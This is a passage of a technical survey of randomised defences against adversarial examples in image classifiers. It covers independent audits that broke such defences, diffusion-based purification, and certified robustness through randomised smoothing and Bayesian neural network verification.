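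Two papers from 2025 use attacks that account for random weights. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* tests its variational BNNs on MNIST with 50-step PGD, with Feng and colleagues' PGD+ and with an attack that makes the network as uncertain as possible. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* extends sampling-based attacks to models that predict a number instead of a class, including a BNN. Because these attacks are random, the paper repeats each experiment several times and reports the spread of the results. Both papers limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel, so their results cannot be compared directly with the figures for Adv-BNN.

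## Audits of many randomised defences

Zimmermann's result concerns one defence on one dataset, so it could be an exception. Other researchers have attacked many published defences, some of them randomised, under a single protocol and compared the remaining accuracy with the accuracy originally claimed.

### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defences from nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a proof and were accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine defences had obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six completely and one partly. Three of the seven rely on random choices at prediction time.

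Stochastic activation pruning switches off randomly chosen units in every layer. Its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a radius of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031 (about 8/255). They also had to stabilise the gradients, which exploded because the defence divided by numbers close to zero.

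The inventors' strongest attack on random resizing and padding used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns. It left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet photographs that the network had originally classified correctly, because the perturbations had overfitted to those patterns. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the full range of patterns and reduced accuracy to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

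The third defence transforms each image before classifying it, for instance by dropping random pixels and filling them in again, or by rebuilding the image from patches of clean ones. Its best versions kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet in the inventors' tests, which they attributed to the attacker not knowing the random draws. Because these transformations have no useful derivative, the auditors combined averaging with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the transformation normally but replaces it with a simple differentiable function when computing the gradient. This attack reduced accuracy to 0%. The inventors replied that the defence may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it chooses and joins the patches, but such an attacker is weaker than the white-box one.

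These figures are for networks without adversarial training, so they are more relevant to RSE than to Adv-BNN.

### Thirteen defences with better tests

Two years later, nearly all researchers proposing defences tested them with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the specific defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined whether these better tests had produced reliable results. They attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences and lowered the accuracy of every one. Six of the thirteen use random draws.

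Mixup Inference is the closest of the six to Adv-BNN, because it adds randomness to an adversarially trained network. It blends the input with a randomly chosen image in proportions of 60 to 40, repeats this 15 times and averages the network's scores. Its inventors reported that it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.5% to about 57% under their adaptive attack, which ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the blends inside each PGD step, which lowered accuracy to 43.9% and cut the gain from about 14.5 points to 1.4.

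ME-Net drops a random selection of pixels, reconstructs the image and classifies it. The inventors tested it with an attack that used one random selection per step. Accuracy under this attack was 35% without adversarial training and 50% with it. Averaging the gradient over 40 selections reduced these figures to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training without ME-Net gives over 40% on the same ResNet-18 design, so adding ME-Net made the network less robust. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used in training was too weak to find the most damaging images. Adv-BNN has the same weakness in principle, since its training also uses one random draw per PGD step.

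Tramèr and colleagues also attacked ME-Net's classifier without the random step and could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, although it had not been adversarially trained. Training on randomly damaged images had therefore made the weights themselves somewhat more robust. This indirectly supports RSE's training method, though a classifier with slightly more than 10% robust accuracy is still a poor defence.

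Two other defences use noise to detect attacks. One compares the network's scores on an image with its scores on noisy copies, and its inventors reported a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10. They had already averaged PGD's gradients over the noise, which made the wrong answer stable under noise, but PGD also made that answer unusually confident, which the detector could detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead optimised the attack to produce scores like those of a clean image from another class. With one type of noise, the detector then caught 17% of the attacked images, and it caught none once they also averaged the new loss over the noise. Averaging over draws is therefore not enough if the attack optimises the wrong loss. The other detector also failed completely.

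A fifth defence, a classifier based on a generative model, was so noisy that it sometimes misclassified unattacked images. An attacker could resubmit an image until the classifier got it wrong. A more serious attack used 100 random draws instead of the defence's ten and targeted the only term in its score that mattered, which reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The sixth defence protects speech recognition by comparing the transcript of a whole recording with that of a randomly chosen opening part. Fooling it required a median distortion of 46 units on a 16-bit scale, compared with 41 for an undefended system.

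Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the developers of all thirteen defences before publication. The developers of twelve confirmed that the evaluations were accurate, and those of the thirteenth did not respond.

### AutoAttack on randomised networks

AutoAttack normally assumes that a network gives the same answer every time. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, changed three of its parts:

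- The two automatic versions of PGD average 20 gradients at every step.
- Square Attack keeps a random change only if it helps on average over 20 forward passes. This takes longer, so they cut the number of trials from 5,000 to 1,000.
- They left out the attack that looks for the nearest boundary between classes. It returns images so close to the boundary that a new random draw will often restore the right answer.

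Each reported result is the mean of five repeated measurements. All nine results for randomised networks were below the published claims, seven of them by more than 10 points. Only 13 of the 49 deterministic networks were more than 10 points below theirs. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since the nine results come from three papers.

Six of them concern JEM, a classifier that can refine an image with random steps before classifying it. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, its inventors had reported 19.8% robust accuracy without refinement and 47.6% with ten steps. Croce and Hein found 6.4% and 9.9%, which reduces the benefit of the random steps from about 28 points to about 4. Their attack ignored those steps, since they crafted the images against the version without refinement and reused them against the version with it.

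The table compares defences that add randomness to adversarial training. It gives robust accuracy in per cent, on STL-10 for Adv-BNN and on CIFAR-10 for the others. The defence that lost the least robust accuracy, 5.9 points, is an adversarially trained ensemble of five residual networks with Gaussian noise inside them, so it is closely related to RSE and Adv-BNN.

| Defence and re-test | Original attack | New attack | Adversarial training alone |
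|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-BNN, Zimmermann | 37.6 | 30.3 | 30.6 |
| Mixup Inference, Tramèr and colleagues | about 57 | 43.9 | 42.5 |
| ME-Net, Tramèr and colleagues | 50 | 32 | over 40 |
| ME-Net, Croce and Hein | 52.8 | 26.3 | – |
| Noisy five-network ensemble, Croce and Hein | 51.5 | 45.6 | – |

Zimmermann's result is typical of this group. In the three rows with a baseline, the randomised network scored from roughly 8 points below adversarial training to 1.4 points above it. The noisy ensemble has no matched baseline. Its 45.6% is slightly higher than the 44.0% that Croce and Hein measured for Madry and colleagues' original model, but the two networks have different designs.

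The ME-Net results show how much measured robustness depends on the attack. AutoAttack left the adversarially trained version with 26.3% accuracy, compared with 32% under Tramèr and colleagues' attack, but left the other version with 18.2%, compared with 15%. Croce and Hein used only 1,000 images because the defence is slow, and the networks may not have been identical. Even so, neither attack was clearly stronger, so a careful re-test may still overstate a randomised defence's robustness by several points.

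### Why RobustBench restricts randomness

RobustBench still refers to three restrictions on the classifiers it ranks. A classifier must generally have non-zero gradients, must always give the same output for the same input, and must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. RSE and Adv-BNN break the second restriction. The restrictions rule out features that can make standard attacks fail without making the classifier more robust.

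The alternative would be to design a new attack for every entry. RobustBench acknowledges that such adaptive evaluations have been very useful, but argues that they take too long and can't be standardised. It therefore restricts which models can enter, so that one fixed set of attacks usually evaluates them accurately. It still welcomes adaptive results from outside. AIcrowd's earlier *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* had a similar rule, requiring every classifier's decision to be deterministic.

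*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. If a randomised defence is not ranked there, claims for it depend on its inventors' own tests until someone else attacks it.

### Ensembles that use one network at a time

Some defences store a few networks and pick one at random for each prediction, so each prediction takes no more computation than with a single network. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that the usual test, PGD adapted to the randomness, can badly overstate the robustness of such ensembles. They built an attack called ARC that works even where adapted PGD fails. Across several datasets, network designs and training methods, they found these ensembles more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network.

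An example with two equally likely networks shows how averaging can mislead the attacker. Suppose the attacker can move the image along one direction by an amount $u$ between $-1$ and $1$, and that a positive score means a correct answer:

$$s_A = 0.5 - 0.6u, \qquad s_B = 1.5 + 1.4u .$$

At $u = 1$, network A has a score of $-0.1$ and fails, while B has a score of 2.9, so the attack succeeds half the time. At $u = -1$, the scores are 1.1 and 0.1, so both networks are right. But the mean cross-entropy loss is higher at $u = -1$ (0.47) than at $u = 1$ (0.40). An attacker who maximises the mean loss perfectly will choose $u = -1$ and conclude that the ensemble is robust. More draws or more steps would not help, because bringing B close to an error raises the mean loss more than causing an error in A does.

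The example doesn't apply directly to RSE and Adv-BNN, which average their predictions. The averaged probability of the correct class is 0.64 at $u=-1$ and 0.71 at $u=1$, so an averaging defence would classify the image correctly at both points. The attacker would be right to prefer $u=-1$.

### Random transformations and learned invariance

Another response to successful attacks was to add more randomness. The BaRT defence draws on 25 image transformations, each with its own random settings. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), Sitawarin and colleagues judged the attack in BaRT's original evaluation ineffective and found that a carefully tuned defence of this type failed against a stronger attack.

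Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, argue that larger or more complicated sets of transformations do not solve the problem. Their first point is that most of these defences are not random enough to need a special attack. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* describes their re-tests, which included random cropping, random rescaling and random activation pruning. If the gradient's variation between draws is only as large as its mean, a single draw gives the right sign 84% of the time. In the earlier one-pixel calculation, that was enough to reach 94% of the full displacement without averaging. Breaking such a defence may require only more steps or a better step size.

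Their second point is a trade-off between robustness and invariance. Let $f$ be the network and $t$ a random transformation. A network without special training may misclassify transformed images, so the defender trains it on them until it gives the same answer with and without the transformation. If this invariance were perfect, then for any perturbation $\xi$,

$$f(t(x+\xi)) = f(x+\xi).$$

If the network is invariant to the transformation, every adversarial example for the bare network also fools the defended one. If it is not invariant, the transformation can disrupt an attack, but it can also make the network misclassify clean images. Suppose an attack fools the bare network on every image, and the transformation leaves the network's answer unchanged on 95% of the attacked images. The defended network can then be right on at most 5% of them, even if the attacker doesn't know about the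 defence.

RSE partly follows this pattern, since its network needed training with the noise to stay accurate on clean images. Gao and colleagues' argument implies that this training also made the noise less of an obstacle to the attacker. The argument is not conclusive for RSE, because a network can learn to ignore noise on clean images and still change its prediction on attacked ones, which often lie close to a boundary between classes. Training with noise can also improve the network $f$ itself, as it did with ME-Net. That improvement would remain with the noise switched off, whereas Gao and colleagues' trade-off concerns the protection that the random step adds at prediction time.

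### An ensemble over resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan revived the noisy ensemble in 2024 with *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*. Their network takes several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions as input and combines predictions from many of its layers. They reported high robust accuracy under AutoAttack and found that attacks on the network produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, which researchers often take as a sign of real robustness.

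Within months, Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated the defence and found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions obscured the gradient. When they applied standard adaptive techniques, the defence lost most of its robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, which showed that recognisable perturbations do not guarantee robustness.

### Purification with diffusion models

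Purification is meant to remove the attacker's changes before an ordinary classifier processes the image. PixelDefend, an early version, altered each image to make it more probable under a generative model. Its inventors claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed attacks on the complete system, partly because they would need too much computation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid most of that computation and reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra robustness.

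Current purifiers mostly use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The defence mixes the input with Gaussian noise,

$$x' = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\epsilon, \qquad 0<a<1,$$

and then lets the diffusion model turn $x'$ back into a clean image. The added noise is meant to swamp the perturbation, and the denoising steps often add further random draws. The attacker has to average over all this randomness and also backpropagate through every denoising step. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, notes that there can be several hundred steps. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reduces the memory needed to compute the exact gradient. It describes purification methods as particularly susceptible once an attacker has accurate gradients.

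The computation these attacks require limits how well anyone can test the defences. *Keep It Real* (2025) estimates a diffusion purifier's worst-case robust accuracy at 14.1% after 100 PGD steps. The attack ran for two days on two high-end graphics processors, each handling 16 images per day. That comes to 64 images, so 14.1% corresponds to nine images and has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

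*Keep It Real* also notes that a purifier can, by chance, misclassify an image that it usually gets right. This matters if a tester counts an image as broken after one wrong answer during the attack. A purifier that fails on 2% of random draws has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 100 draws, even without an attack. Testers can avoid this error by saving the final image and classifying it again with fresh draws.

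*NADD* averages 20 draws per gradient and measures robust accuracy on 512 images, which gives a standard error of about 2 points when accuracy is near 50%. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) attacks its own purifier with BPDA and averaging, but doesn't test a rival this way because each run of the rival needs three diffusion passes. The paper instead predicts that the rival would behave like another purifier that did slightly better against weaker attacks.

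*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which studies purifiers that protect AI agents from altered images such as web-shop pages, has more thorough checks. Its attack computes the gradient through every denoising step and averages the loss over noise draws. When robust accuracy was remeasured with 32 fresh draws, it stayed within 2.6 points of the original for three purifiers, so the attack had not overfitted to particular draws.

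A second check continued the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a run of Auto-PGD. Accuracy fell by another 2.5 points for one purifier and by 15 points for the other (uncertainty interval 2.5 to 30), so the shorter attack had clearly not converged for the second. A third check raised the radius to 128/255 on ten pages, and the two purifiers still had accuracies of 30% and 35%. By Feng and colleagues' rule, accuracy above chance at such a large radius would mean that the attack was still failing, but ten pages are too few to decide this.

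### How auditors choose their targets

Auditors may prefer defences they expect to be able to break, and a failed attempt to break one makes a less interesting paper. Defences could therefore fail more often in audits than they would in a random sample.

The audits differ in how exposed they are to this problem. Athalye and colleagues used every paper from one conference that met their criteria, which left them little choice. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that each illustrated a different idea, and took only one when they expected two to fail in the same way. They report all their initial choices, including one deterministic defence they had expected to withstand their attacks. Their attacks succeeded against all thirteen defences, but this still does not estimate how often published defences fail. Croce and Hein depended on inventors sharing a model or code, and several did not reply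 or could not provide them.

The auditors' choice of defences affects the failure rate, but an adversarial example that fools ME-Net does so whatever their reasons for testing it. That choice also does not explain why ordinary adversarial training held up when the same auditors tested it. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for Madry and colleagues' network, and Croce and Hein lowered its accuracy by only 3 points.

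These three audits did not test RSE or Adv-BNN. Their results apply less directly to RSE than to Adv-BNN, because the audited defences without adversarial training mostly changed the image or switched units off, and none of them added Gaussian noise before every convolution layer.

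## What can be proved about a noisy classifier

Robust accuracy measured with an attack can fall when someone finds a better attack. A certificate avoids this by proving that no change within a given radius alters the prediction. Gaussian noise on the pixels, which RSE adds without proving robustness, became the basis of certificates for large image classifiers. Noise on the weights doesn't lead to the same kind of proof, so certificates for BNNs need a different, more laborious method.

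### Certificates from differential privacy

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) presented the first certified defence that worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. The method, PixelDP, is based on differential privacy, which adds noise to the results of database queries so that they barely depend on any single record. PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records.

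With Laplace noise, a small change to the image can change the average probability of any class by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is proportional to the size of the change divided by the size of the noise. The leading class can lose at most this factor and its rivals can gain at most the same factor, so the prediction cannot change if

$$\mathbb{E}[p_1] > e^{2\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}[p_2],$$

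where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the leading class and the runner-up. If their averages are 0.9 and 0.1, the prediction is safe for any $\varepsilon$ below about 1.1. Gaussian noise needs a small extra term in the condition.

The guarantee holds for anything computed from the noisy signal, so the layers after the noise need no special design. The designer can add the noise to the pixels or after the first layer. If it is added after the first layer, training must limit how strongly that layer amplifies changes to the image. Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding the noise early, because the limits of successive layers multiply together and the bounds become loose when the noise is added deeper in the network.

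Liu and colleagues, who invented RSE, wrote that PixelDP used a very similar idea and pointed out that their paper had appeared first. They thought robustness had more to do with regularisation and ensembles than with privacy, and from that view they developed a training method but no certificate.

### The majority vote under Gaussian noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a stronger guarantee for a simpler procedure. Take any base classifier $f$ that returns a label. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often when the image has Gaussian noise on every pixel value:

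$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\epsilon) = c\big), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the share of the vote for the winning label and $p_B$ the share for the runner-up. Then $g$ returns the same label for every image within a Euclidean distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$.

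The proof compares two clouds of noisy images, one around the original image $x$ and one around the attacked image $x + \xi$. The clouds have the same shape, and they overlap heavily if $\xi$ is short compared with $\sigma$. A classifier that answers "A" on most of the first cloud must then also answer "A" on much of the second.

To find out how much, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible base classifier with two classes. It answers "A" on a share $p_A$ of the first cloud and on as little of the second as possible. Such a classifier should give its wrong answers at the points that are rare in the first cloud but common in the second. These are the points furthest in the direction of $\xi$, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to $\xi$. On the second cloud it still answers "A" with probability

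$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\xi\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is more than one half as long as $\|\xi\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This is the formula for $R$ with $p_B = 1 - p_A$.

The result holds for any $f$, including a network of any size. It is also tight: nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because $f$ could be the worst classifier with those shares. If $f$ is linear, smoothing does not change its decisions, and $R$ equals the true distance to the boundary. Smoothing the linear classifier used earlier to compare noise with an attack would therefore measure its robustness without increasing it.

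### A worked example

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the winning label gets 99% of the vote and the runner-up at most 1%. Then

$$R = \frac{0.25}{2}\,(2.33 + 2.33) \approx 0.58 .$$

For the same noise and probabilities, PixelDP's condition guarantees a radius of only about 0.14.

If an attacker changes each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values by $a$, the Euclidean length of the change is $a\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4a$. The certificate covers lengths up to 0.58, so it covers every attack that changes each value by at most $0.58/55.4 \approx 0.0105$, or about 2.7/255. The usual radius of 8/255 allows changes of length up to 1.74, three times the certified length. No other conversion would raise the 2.7/255 limit, because the proof is tight in every direction.

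More noise gives larger radii if the base classifier can tolerate it. With $\sigma = 1$, a vote of about 96% would be enough to certify a length of 1.74, but the noise would then have a standard deviation as large as the range of pixel values. As expected, Cohen and colleagues found that networks with little noise had high certified accuracy at small radii but zero at large ones, and that more noise allowed larger radii but reduced the number of images certified at small ones.

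### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a deep network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common label.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often that label appears.
3. Compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, use it in the formula, with one minus the bound in place of $p_B$. Otherwise decline to certify the image.

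If 99% of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the lower bound is about 98.9%, and the radius in the example shrinks only from 0.58 to 0.57. With 99 out of 100 copies, the bound would be about 91% and the radius 0.34.

Sampling also limits the certifiable radius. Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability, at 99.9% confidence, is $0.001^{1/n}$. For 100,000 copies this gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 at $\sigma = 0.25$. Reaching 1.74 with that noise would take about four trillion copies, all with the same label. Certifying with 100,000 copies already took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image.

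The confidence level applies to each image separately, so if a tester certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average. The certificate also applies to the exact vote, which a deployed classifier can only estimate. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure uses fewer copies and abstains if the vote is too close. With 100 copies, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs. An attacker can make it abstain much more often by bringing the vote near a tie.

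### How much of RSE the proof covers

Cohen and colleagues list RSE among the earlier methods that used similar techniques without proving a guarantee. RSE's first noise layer adds Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ to the pixels. Their theorem allows $f$ to be random, so everything after that layer, including the other noise layers, can count as $f$. If RSE predicted by majority vote, the radius formula would apply to it directly.

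RSE averages probabilities instead of counting votes, but a more general result that Cohen and colleagues cite covers this case. Let $\bar{p}(x)$ be the average probability of a class under the noise. Moving the image by a distance $r$ can change $\Phi^{-1}(\bar{p}(x))$ by at most $r/\sigma$. In the worst case, this value falls by $r/\sigma$ for the leading class and rises by $r/\sigma$ for a rival, so the same radius formula holds with average probabilities in place of vote shares.

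RSE therefore has some provable robustness. If the noisy network gives the correct class an average probability of at least 85%, no change of length 0.21 can alter the averaged prediction. Liu and colleagues reported that the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded about 20% of the time at this average distortion. At least part of RSE's resistance to such small changes is probably real, although Liu and colleagues did not report how many images meet the 85% threshold.

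The proof is much less informative about the usual radius. At an average probability of 99%, RSE's radius is 0.47, or about 2.1/255 for each colour value. The 50 passes that Liu and colleagues used for each prediction would certify an even smaller radius. Even if all 50 agreed on a label chosen beforehand, the lower bound on the vote would be 87% and the radius 0.23, or about 1/255 for each colour value.

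The noise in RSE's inner layers does not appear in the formula, so it can help only indirectly, if training with it makes the network more accurate on noisy images. Under PixelDP's argument, inner noise could in principle count toward the guarantee, but only if training limited how much the earlier layers amplify changes to the image, and RSE's training does not.

### Why noise on the weights is different

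The proof for pixel noise works because when an attacker changes the image, the distribution of noisy images shifts but still overlaps the original one. If the noise is on the weights, the same distribution of networks classifies both the original and the attacked image, and nothing prevents all of those networks from changing their prediction at the same point.

Suppose the attacker moves an image by a distance $u$ in one direction, and a random network gives the correct class the score

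$$s = w\,(0.001 - u), \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(1,\, 0.1^2).$$

Practically every network is right at $u = 0$ and wrong at $u = 0.002$. The vote at the original image is therefore unanimous, even though the boundary is only 0.001 away. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the image would have revealed the boundary, because the correct class would have received only 50.2% of the vote and the formula would have given a radius of 0.001.

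Noise on the weights of the first layer produces noise in that layer's outputs, but the size of the output noise depends on the image and, in Adv-BNN, on parameters learned in training. A proof based on this noise would need limits on the weights that Adv-BNN doesn't impose. One could add pixel noise to Adv-BNN and certify the combination, but the certificate would come from the pixel noise.

### Checking sampled networks one by one

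A certificate for a BNN has to account for its networks' outputs on every image in the region. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, do this one network at a time. They draw a set of weights from the posterior, use an existing verification method to check whether any image in the region changes the output too much, and repeat. They then use the share of networks that pass to estimate the probability that a randomly drawn network is robust.

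Sampling stops when the estimate is within 0.075 of the true probability with 92.5% confidence. This takes at most 292 networks, or at most 181 if the probability is close to 0 or 1.

Each check takes a lot of computation, which limited the experiments. Cardelli and colleagues verified a fully connected network with 512 hidden units that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens, and let only a small marked part of each image vary. For the full MNIST task and a two-class traffic-sign task, where the network had about 4.3 million parameters, they used FGSM and PGD instead of the verification method. Those results are statistical estimates of how often random networks withstand the two attacks, and do not prove that adversarial examples are absent.

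### Bounding the share of safe weights

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, check whole regions of weights at once. They define probabilistic safety as

$$P_{\text{safe}} = P_{w}\big(f(x'; w) \text{ is correct for every } x' \text{ in the region}\big).$$

For a classifier, "correct" here means that the network gives the same label as the BNN gave for the original image. The method computes a lower bound on this probability:

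1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and put an interval around each weight. Together the intervals form a box.
2. Pass the box of weights and the region of images through the network layer by layer, keeping the lowest and highest value that each unit could take.
3. If the right label wins even for the worst combination of final values, every network in the box is safe on every image in the region.
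4. Repeat with new draws, merge the boxes that overlap and add up the posterior probability of all the safe boxes.

Step 2 is called interval bound propagation. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input between 0.4 and 0.6, their product lies between 0.36 and 0.66. The unit's sum then lies between the sum of the lowest products and the sum of the highest. These limits are safe but pessimistic, because they assume every weight and input takes its worst value at the same time. A second version, which keeps linear bounds instead of intervals, gave slightly tighter limits on an aircraft collision-avoidance task but took about five times as long.

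The proof becomes more pessimistic as the number of weights grows. For independent Gaussian weights, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its intervals. For a single box to contain 90% of the posterior of a network with a million weights, each interval must extend about 5.3 standard deviations on either side of the mean. The proof must then allow for all million weights being that far from their means at once, each in the most harmful direction, which essentially never happens in a random draw.

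On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues used a radius of 0.025 for networks with one hidden layer but only 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, for those with two. At the smaller radius, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units had a probabilistic safety above 0.9 on more than half of 100 test images. With 512 units per layer, the bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 random draws. These bounds were tight, but at a radius far smaller than the 0.1 to 0.3 that other researchers use to attack MNIST networks.

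### A random draw and the averaged decision

Probabilistic safety is a guarantee about a single randomly drawn network, and it holds even against an attacker who sees which network was drawn. RSE and Adv-BNN average over many draws, so their users need a guarantee about the averaged decision, which neither implies probabilistic safety nor follows from it.

Suppose ten equally likely networks each have one adversarial example in the region, and no two share the same one. No network is safe across the whole region, so probabilistic safety is zero. But at least nine of the ten networks are right on any image in the region, so a majority vote is always correct there.

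Suppose 60% of the networks are safe everywhere but give the correct one of two classes a probability of only 0.51, while the others can give it zero. Probabilistic safety is 0.6 and a majority vote is still correct, but the averaged probability can fall to $0.6 \times 0.51 \approx 0.31$, so an averaging defence fails. If every safe network instead gave the correct class at least 0.9, the average could not fall below $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$, and the averaged decision would be safe.

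Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, bound both quantities. For the averaged decision, they divide the space of weights into boxes, find the lowest and highest probability that the networks in each box can give to a class over the whole region, and average these limits, weighting each box by its posterior probability. These bounds are certain for the given posterior, unlike those of Cardelli and colleagues or of randomised smoothing, which hold with a stated confidence.

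Their largest image network had 471,000 parameters and distinguished two classes of colour traffic signs. The bounds became useful only after adversarial training. In one example with a radius of 2/255, the averaged probability of "speed limit" for a 50 km/h sign could not fall below 0.81, so no adversarial example existed. For a nonsense sign, the upper bound for every class was below 0.75. This proved that the BNN stayed uncertain on every image within that radius, so PGD+, the attack that lowers a network's uncertainty, could not have succeeded there.

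### Training for a certificate

The bounds are tighter when the network is trained with them. In *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021) changed the cross-entropy loss used in Bayesian training to reflect the worst case over the allowed region. They report certifiably robust BNNs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) describes a 2021 method of this kind that samples sets of weights during training and applies interval bounds to each resulting network.

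Adv-BNN trains with PGD, which can underestimate the worst loss, so a low loss under PGD does not prove robustness. A low loss under interval bounds does, for the networks and images checked, because these bounds overestimate the worst loss. Feng and colleagues found errors in the attack code for Wicker and colleagues' 2021 method, but a certificate from interval bounds does not depend on an attack.

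### Certified results on a common scale

The published certificates assume different limits on the attacker, so their radii are hard to compare. The last column of the table converts each radius into the largest change the attacker could make to every pixel value at once.

| Certificate | Network and data | Certified result | Radius | Limit per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 60% of images | Length 0.1 | 0.46/255 |
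| Cohen and colleagues, $\sigma=0.25$ | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 49% of images | Length 0.5 | 0.33/255 |
| Cohen and colleagues, $\sigma=1$ | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 12% of images | Length 3.0 | 2.0/255 |
| Wicker and colleagues, 2020 | Two layers of 256 units, MNIST | Over half of 100 images, for at least 90% of draws | 0.001 per pixel | 0.26/255 |
| Wicker and colleagues, 2023 | 471,000 parameters, two kinds of traffic sign | One example image | 2/255 per pixel | 2/255 |

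All of these limits are well below 8/255, the radius at which the best network on RobustBench has a measured, but not proved, accuracy of 73.71%. The conversion understates smoothing's guarantee, which also covers larger changes to a few pixels. Certified networks also lose accuracy on unattacked images. Cohen and colleagues' two ImageNet networks correctly classified 67% and 44% of such images, and PixelDP's noise reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.5% to 87%.

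*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) avoids using a single noise level for all images, because that causes the trade-off between small and large radii. *Position* (2025) judges Cohen and colleagues' kind of analysis more effective than analyses based on differential privacy, but argues, as its subtitle puts it, that certified robustness "does not (yet) imply model security".

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the highest recent figures, for attacks limited by the sum of all changes to the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 84.3% when the sum is at most 0.5 and 76.1% when it is at most 3.0, against 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. A sum of 3.0 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, but spread over the whole image it is only 0.25/255 per value.

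These figures need an independent check. The method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. A bound for the approximation is proved for the real network only if it also accounts for the approximation error.

Other recent guarantees concern average performance on new data rather than a safe radius around one image. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) analyses smoothed majority votes with PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the expected error of classifiers drawn from a distribution. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* gives bounds of this type for linear models.

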